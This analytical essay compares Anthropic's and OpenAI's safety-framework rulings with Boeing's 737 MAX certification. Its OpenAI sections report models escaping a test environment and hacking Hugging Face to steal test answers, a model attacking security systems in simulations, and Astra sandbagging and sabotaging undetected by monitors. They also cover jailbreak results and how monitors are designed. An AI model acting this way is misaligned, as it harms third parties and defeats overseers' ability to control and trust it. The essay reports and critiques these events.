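On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its earlier models had needed only the less strict ASL-2. ASL-3 added protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) and against use of the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the trigger for ASL-3 was a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to obtain, produce or use such weapons.

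Under Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASL-2 was enough only if the company determined that a model was far enough from the triggers, so doubt favoured stricter safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 and the company could not apply it at once, the company had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in internal tests, Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Kaplan, who had become responsible scaling officer seven months earlier, told TIME that someone might be able to use the model to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had met the trigger, so it adopted ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional action" without concluding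 that the trigger had been met. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if later tests were reassuring, and it ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and Claude's answers for content about such weapons. Anthropic also improved its detection of jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, and paid outsiders who found new ones.

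Anthropic could have called Claude Opus 4 safe enough for ASL-2, and no outsider could have proved it wrong. Instead, it accepted the expense of the safeguards and some bad publicity, although warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Even so, the company adopted protections it might otherwise have argued itself out of, because its rule counted doubt against the model.

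### The commitments that changed beforehand

Anthropic had loosened some of its commitments in the months before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including tests to detect when a model was approaching it, before training a model that needed ASL-3. Such a promise stops a company from writing the next rule when it already has a model that the rule might restrict. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in March 2025, dropped this promise. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and it promised to reconsider its whole list of triggers whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

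Obsolete reported the change on the day of the release. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. That was correct, and the company had recorded the change in its changelog, so "quietly" is somewhat unfair. But the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which were still missing when Claude Opus 4 came out.

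Anthropic also changed ASL-3 itself. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the range of thieves from whom the standard had to protect the model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any employee compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger from such a model lay in large numbers of people using it without restrictions, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than theft, and that few employees could steal it. The argument is plausible, although a thief who put the weights online would give everyone a copy without the classifiers.

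There is no public evidence that Anthropic made the change to suit Claude Opus 4. But the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who proposed the change under the policy, very likely knew which model it would apply to first. The board, which had to approve the change, was behind schedule in filling its seats. TIME had reported in 2024 that the trust would choose three of five directors by that November, but when Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

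Anthropic therefore seems to have acted against its immediate interest, but it had already reduced the cost of doing so. In the invented example from the first section, a halt cost the developer $1 billion and a disaster would cost it $10 billion, so halting paid off only if the chance of disaster was above 10 percent. If the developer could instead remove the danger with safeguards costing $50 million, it would gain by applying them at any chance above 0.5 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the safeguards would save it an expected $500 million, ten times their cost, so even a selfish developer would want them.

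The decision on Claude Opus 4 was closer to the case in which the remedy costs the developer less, because Anthropic could sell the model from the day it announced the safeguards. The decision is good evidence that a developer can judge itself fairly when it can afford the remedy, but not of how it would judge a trigger that would keep a finished model off the market for months.

### The end of the pledge to pause

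The pause was the most expensive remedy in Anthropic's framework. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with Version 3.0, which requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Two weeks earlier, the company had ruled out one of the framework's triggers for Claude Opus 4.6 but warned that doing so with confidence was becoming harder.

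Anthropic's main reason was competition. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also pointed to the lack of federal rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's own assessment that its hope for such frameworks to become industry standards or shape the law had been only partly fulfilled.

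*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had a clause under which the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

That clause helps defend Anthropic against the charge of bad faith, but it weakens the case for a rewrite. If the company could already lower its standards when a reckless rival got ahead, it did not need to give up the pledge in advance. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and invoked the exception when a rival made that necessary, with evidence that others could examine.

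thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people relied on the old promises, and that breaking them will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its word in a particular case. In the second of his two posts, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites the analyst Peter Wildeford, for whom a failure by Anthropic to follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it leads, would mean that voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

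Anthropic gave up its duty to stop developing a dangerous model, but it remains free to stop, as it made explicit in Version 3.1 in April. Some of the press coverage overstated this change. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model.

The rewrite also changed the effect of uncertainty. In May 2025, uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 led to stricter safeguards. Version 3 requires Anthropic to delay because of its lead only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, so uncertainty about rivals allows it to continue. Such uncertainty will be common, because developers keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic expects that it often "will not have enough information" to know whether the conditions apply.

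A better argument for the change follows from Holden Karnofsky's remark that the old rules put enormous pressure on staff to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. If meeting a trigger no longer forces the company to stop, its staff have less reason to deny that a model has met it. Anthropic would then get more honest determinations in exchange for weaker consequences.

### The research trigger in November 2026

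Events later in 2026 are consistent with that argument. Anthropic revised the policy four times after February, and the latest known revision is Version 3.4, from July. Anthropic listed no change to the responsible scaling officer's duties in any of the four, but Version 3.4 made the trigger for automated research harder to meet. Anthropic explained that it would not count the trigger as met, even if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed.

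Anthropic nevertheless decided a few months later that it had met the trigger. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes two versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The earlier one warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a report concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

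Anthropic's incentives were mixed, so this was not clearly another determination against its own interest. Investors may welcome the news that a company's research is accelerating. Max Tegmark, a critic of the company, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. According to Techkoll, he accuses Anthropic's leaders of presenting AI that can build itself as a competitive advantage in private conversations with potential investors. Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to be candid that its own policy does not, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important.

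On a literal reading, the determination changed few of Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and it had just concluded that its newest released model had not. The duty to delay can apply to a forthcoming model, but only if no competitor will soon have a similar one.

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes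 next AI model to January* that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

The delay of at least six weeks is stronger evidence of restraint than the release of Claude Opus 4, because it costs far more than a set of classifiers. Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no incident had prompted it. He also said that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close behind, so the delay was probably voluntary. If it was, the same executives could end it without breaking any commitment in the policy.

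## Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new model of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design meets safety rules. The manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The employees who do this work act for the government, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them, so they have much the same conflict of interest as staff who judge their employer's AI models.

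The system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it to make the case for stricter regulation, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's emails and records.

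### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft for more than 50 years. It used to appoint engineers individually, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. A former Boeing engineer who worked under that system told The Seattle Times that he and his colleagues knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the same decisions the FAA would.

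In 2005, the FAA created a program that lets companies it authorizes choose their own certifiers. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of them. Their questions to the FAA went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly because the agency wanted its experts to receive fewer inquiries.

The FAA intended to delegate routine matters and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior. That was about one engineer for every 62 Boeing employees who did certification work, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

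### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled. In one test manoeuvre, the control column did not resist the pilot as smoothly as the rules required. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Before both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

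In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four certifiers knew about this test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them did.

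In June 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling the MCAS software a new function would bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A certifier agreed to the plan. In its reply to the committee, Boeing said it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, by name and as a new system. That may be true, but an international team that reviewed the certification for the FAA found that different groups at the agency had received different fragments of information, which made the danger hard to recognize.

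Certifiers also raised two well-founded concerns about MCAS, but the FAA did not hear about either. In 2015, a certifier asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble for MCAS. In 2016, after a test pilot had difficulty controlling the aircraft, a certifier asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation".

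In March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

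Boeing also failed to update its certification plans, so the FAA's oversight office did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. Better communication within the FAA might have exposed the problem even with delegation in place.

Responsibility for the approval was split. Two executives approved the redesign, and the FAA left the certification work on MCAS to Boeing and certified the whole aircraft on 8 March 2017. Teal received restricted stock options after the aircraft's first flight, as thanks for keeping to the schedule.

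The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Its draft report found that Boeing had complied with the rules. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. A certifier who only checked compliance could therefore have done the job honestly and still missed the danger.

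### Pressure on the certifiers

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its certifiers about undue pressure, and more than 520 people took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

- 39 percent, or about 200 people, said that they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure. Of these, 80 percent had experienced it more than once.
- 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.
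- 97 percent understood how to report it.

Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their roles as company experts and as representatives of the FAA.

Only about a third of the certifiers took part, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else had felt pressure, the 200 who did would make up about 13 percent of all 1,500 certifiers. The survey does not show how often pressure led someone to approve an unsafe design. Many people knew how to use the reporting procedure but were afraid to, which suggests that having one is not enough.

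Leverkuhn and Teal knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that undue pressure was not a significant problem. John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft, testified that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat certifiers, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it.

The FAA had already tried to make the unit more independent. After finding that certifiers had represented Boeing's interests instead of the agency's, it reached a settlement with the company that took effect in January 2016. Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company. That promise covered only those two people, and the rest still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Ten months after the settlement took effect, certifiers reported widespread pressure. The FAA could remove a certifier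 who served the company instead of the agency, but it rarely did. Removing one engineer, who had been appointed under the older system, took more than three years.

Pressure also affected the FAA. According to the committee, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787 Dreamliner's lightning protection. In a later survey, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's certification service said outside pressure was interfering with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey responded, so the true share is uncertain. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A company may still influence the final decision when an outside body makes it.

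### The case for delegation

American airlines had an exceptional safety record during the years of delegation. From 2010 to 2018, they had one passenger fatality, while there were more than ten million commercial flights a year in American airspace. Deaths per passenger fell by 95 percent over twenty years. Regulators in other countries also delegate certification, because manufacturers' engineers know their products best.

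This record is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but weak evidence that delegation makes it safer. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to safety, and many of the aircraft in service predated the 2005 program. The FAA grounded two aircraft developed under that program, the 787, which had battery fires, and the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that delegation did not cause all the problems with either aircraft.

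The FAA also lacked the staff to do the work itself. Unions representing its engineers and inspectors wanted it to keep more of the oversight. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, they warned that trusting a company to always judge correctly when it has a large financial stake "contradicts human nature". The unions stood to gain from more jobs at the agency, but events soon supported their warning.

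The certifiers who questioned MCAS noticed weaknesses that an outsider with less knowledge of the aircraft might have missed, which is a good argument for using insiders. But they raised their concerns with colleagues who had a schedule to keep, and Boeing could settle the matter without telling the regulator. An AI developer with excellent testers could likewise make a poor determination if the testers' doubts never reach someone who is free to act on them.

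### Which protections Congress added

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the gaps the MAX case had exposed.

The FAA must assign advisers who stay in regular contact with the company employees who certify aircraft. Manufacturers of large airliners must also tell the agency about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. MCAS was such a system, so Boeing would now have to disclose its details even if no certifier raised them.

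The act made it illegal for supervisors at these manufacturers to interfere with certifiers' work for the FAA, and allows civil penalties. Interference includes harassment and threats, as well as other duties that conflict with the certifier's role.

The FAA must now approve new certifiers, which restores some of the control it gave up in 2005. But the manufacturer still employs them and sets their pay.

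The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published its audit only two months after the act passed, so the audit could not test these changes. The OIG found that Boeing's certification unit was still not set up to ensure that its members were independent enough, and doubted that the FAA could reliably identify serious new risks there. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the OIG's conclusion that "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, and the OIG lists two as still open. One concerns the rules for adding new technology to existing models, and the other how the FAA's pilot-training group documents its decisions. The other twelve may have led to real improvements, but a closed recommendation is only evidence that the agency took the steps it had promised.

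The best evidence on whether certifiers became more independent is a February 2024 report by an expert panel that Congress required in the same act. The panel reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers still had a strong means of influence because they could retaliate through certifiers' salaries and decisions about whom to furlough first.

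### An officer with no regulator to call

The comparison with AI is limited because aviation had an outside regulator that could refuse to certify an aircraft, and detailed technical standards that Boeing could not rewrite on its own. A certifier with a concern could show the FAA that the aircraft did not fit a specific rule, such as the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. Direct access to a regulator would help an AI developer's safety officer much less if no regulator could stop the model. The officer also has to apply triggers that the company wrote, and at Anthropic the responsible scaling officer can also interpret them.

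The lack of an outside standard probably makes self-judgment riskier at an AI developer than it was at Boeing. A colleague can less easily prove that an officer has given in to pressure, and the officer can less easily resist it by citing a rule. Two crashes with similar causes also made Boeing's errors undeniable, whereas a developer might wrongly clear a model for years without an accident that reveals the mistake.

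However, fixed standards allowed Boeing to set aside a valid concern because it had found no violation of a requirement. If a safety framework instead requires a convincing argument that the risk is low, staff have less excuse to dismiss a concern for that reason, provided that whoever judges the argument is willing to reject it.

The protections would also have to suit the person who holds the job. Protection from retaliation matters most to an employee whose manager controls their salary, and it would do little about the conflict of interest created by a founder's shares. If the officer is a founder, giving the decision to someone without a large stake in the company would be the equivalent of taking pay out of Boeing's control.

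## OpenAI's rulings on GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the report and recommends what to do. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation.

Under this system, OpenAI decided in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misuse by hackers, but not the safeguards meant for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. On 1 September, it ruled that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework, and it released the model two days later.

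### The Safety Advisory Group

The advisory group has some real authority. According to OpenAI, it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, approves the company's accounts of how each danger could lead to disaster, and can ask for more tests or an independent expert's opinion before making a recommendation.

However, management, which would be responsible for halting a model, also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and management can reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delay could soon lose the seat. Management can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but management has the final say.

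Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but the framework does not require the committee to approve a release in advance, so management's decision stands if the committee does nothing.

### High, Critical and the duty to halt

The framework defines a High and a Critical level for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

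In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help;
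- devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards and its security standards. When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not written any standards for the Critical level. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

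The framework gives no figure for how far safeguards must reduce the risk. It lists examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but a critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The advisory group and management have to decide for each model how much reduction is enough.

### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one test, which simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

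Some evidence weighed against a High rating. OpenAI regarded success on all three tests as necessary for the rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The security company Irregular also gave the model more complex attacks to plan and carry out, and it completed none of them. OpenAI could have used this evidence to argue that the model was not High, but it resolved the doubt in favor of the stricter classification, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

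Because of that decision, OpenAI had to monitor conversations about hacking, send some risky requests to a weaker model and ask some customers to prove their identity. It set its monitor to catch as much as possible, so the monitor also flagged a lot of harmless work.

The advisory group then found these safeguards sufficient, although outside testers had broken through part of them. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a single jailbreak that got prohibited answers to 78 percent of a set of test requests within 200 attempts per request. Other testers found six jailbreaks that worked on every request they tried. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over these findings, because such jailbreaks take skill to find and the company could still detect the people using them. This may have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself judged how much the weaknesses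 mattered, and the testers could only report them.

### The dispute over the missing safeguards

For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. These safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The alleged omission could be illegal because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

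OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

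The phrase does appear in the framework, in a table with separate columns for the harm and the required safeguards at each level. According to the harm column, a skilled hacking model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could escape OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column contains no such condition. Another table lists "potential" responses, including a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any category, whether or not anyone has found it to be autonomous. The word "potential" makes this table less binding, but it is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reading.

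OpenAI's best argument is that applying the rule to a model without autonomy would not serve the rule's purpose. If only an autonomous model can cause this harm, safeguards against other models would not protect anyone from it. The framework allows a version of this argument, since OpenAI can show that misalignment is under control by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, but the framework calls for test results as evidence.

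The two readings therefore differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the literal wording, OpenAI had to prove in a safeguards report that the model lacked autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, it did not need to write the report unless someone showed that the model had autonomy. This difference would hardly matter if there were a reliable test of autonomy, but OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line.

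OpenAI had some evidence for its conclusion. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on the substitute tests and that internal experts, including the advisory group, agreed. The company had also spent five months monitoring how its models behaved when its staff used them for coding, and saw little sign of misalignment. However, it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report, because the monitoring covered actions only after they happened and could not prevent harm.

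The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks alone. OpenAI also published findings that supported the critics. The company wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was better at sabotage than earlier models and warned against relying too much on a model's inability to do harm. However, Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage, and found that it rarely deceived anyone unprompted. These findings don't prove that the model was autonomous in OpenAI's sense, but together they make it hard to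 rule out.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it acted as though the model did. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but there it acted as though the model lacked the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the duty would probably have applied even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework. The safeguards it accepted mostly affected customers, while those it declined could have slowed its own engineers' use of its best coding model. That gave OpenAI a motive to decline them, but does not prove that the motive affected the decision.

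OpenAI disclosed its interpretation, but only on the day it released the model, too late for anyone to object. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, whereas OpenAI wrote this rule and chose the reading that favoured itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. She adds that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model's release. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 after the fact, but the office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

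### The models that escaped in July

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts thought the models had already met the Critical trigger. The models had worked without human guidance and used a zero-day to reach the internet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the framework put them at Critical. He acknowledged a possible defence, which is that one route to Critical requires exploits of all severity levels and the break-in might not have involved the most serious kind. But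 the framework has a second route, which requires only a new attack strategy against a well-defended target.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the trigger, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical. It had therefore not rated either of the escaped models Critical, and it did not explain why in either announcement.

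The escape also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly acted on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that OpenAI's own condition seemed to apply. Constantin cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. We can learn little from the escape about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model. But the escape does show the danger of waiting for a model to demonstrate autonomy before applying safeguards, because the demonstration may be the accident the safeguards were meant to prevent.

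Better monitoring might well have stopped the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring in place. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. It is easier to design a monitor to catch a known escape, so the replay probably overstates how well the system would handle a new kind.

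### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI began testing Astra's hacking ability in early August. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it announced this the next day. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. It also required monitoring of every use of Astra in which the model could take actions. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

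OpenAI made this ruling against a valuable product quickly, before it had firm evidence. But *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 10 August 2026) reported that the company also made clear it would release Astra eventually, so the people still assessing the model and its safeguards knew which outcome management expected.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the escape and the early evidence about Astra, but it later wrote that the two-week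 pause had followed the escape. It is therefore unclear how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of Astra's test results alone.

OpenAI restarted the largest run, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra, on 28 August, after putting new security rules in place. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical trigger. In expert-led tests, Astra had already found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

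In the same announcement, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the framework's requirement to halt never stopped all work on the model. The company paused some of the work while it suspected that Astra was Critical, and by the time it was sure, it had already decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI can argue that this complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable standards. It wrote new security requirements in August and let each piece of work resume once that work met them. That is a sensible way to resume dangerous work. However, OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to add the Critical standards to its framework first, and it did not do so. Outsiders could read a summary of the new requirements, but they had no standard from before the ruling to compare them with.

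OpenAI released the public version of Astra on 3 September with limits on its hacking ability. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. The company acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by organizations defending themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Who judged Astra's safeguards

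OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient. Under the framework, the advisory group makes that assessment and management makes the decision, but the 1 September announcement says only "we believe", without specifying who made the judgment. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the company also had not said who decided in August to slow Astra down.

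The company published several results in Astra's favour:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of the harmful requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the July escape, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.
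- In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These are large improvements, but most of the comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just hacked another company. They show that Astra was safer than Sol in these respects, but not that it was safe enough for its greater abilities, as the framework requires.

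OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which weakened the company's case. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors did not detect it, and Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that this happened when it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break safety rules. But monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, and if Astra can hide its intentions when told to, its good behaviour in other tests is also somewhat weaker evidence. Outsiders know about this result only because OpenAI published it, and OpenAI's own managers decided how much weight to give it.

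Outsiders had a smaller role. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test what Astra could do. At the release, it mentioned external jailbreak tests and referred readers to Astra's system card for details. Such tests can show how capable a model is or how easily its safeguards fail. OpenAI's 1 September announcement did not name any outside body that had agreed the safeguards were sufficient, and the framework did not require such agreement. The company did not reach its agreements with outside assessors until November.

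### The preparedness team and the new rules

The team that had traditionally assessed OpenAI's catastrophic risks may no longer have existed when the company ruled on Astra. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI told The Next Web on 18 August that it had "not disbanded" the team. It said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle separate dangers, so the dispute is mostly about whether they still count as a team.

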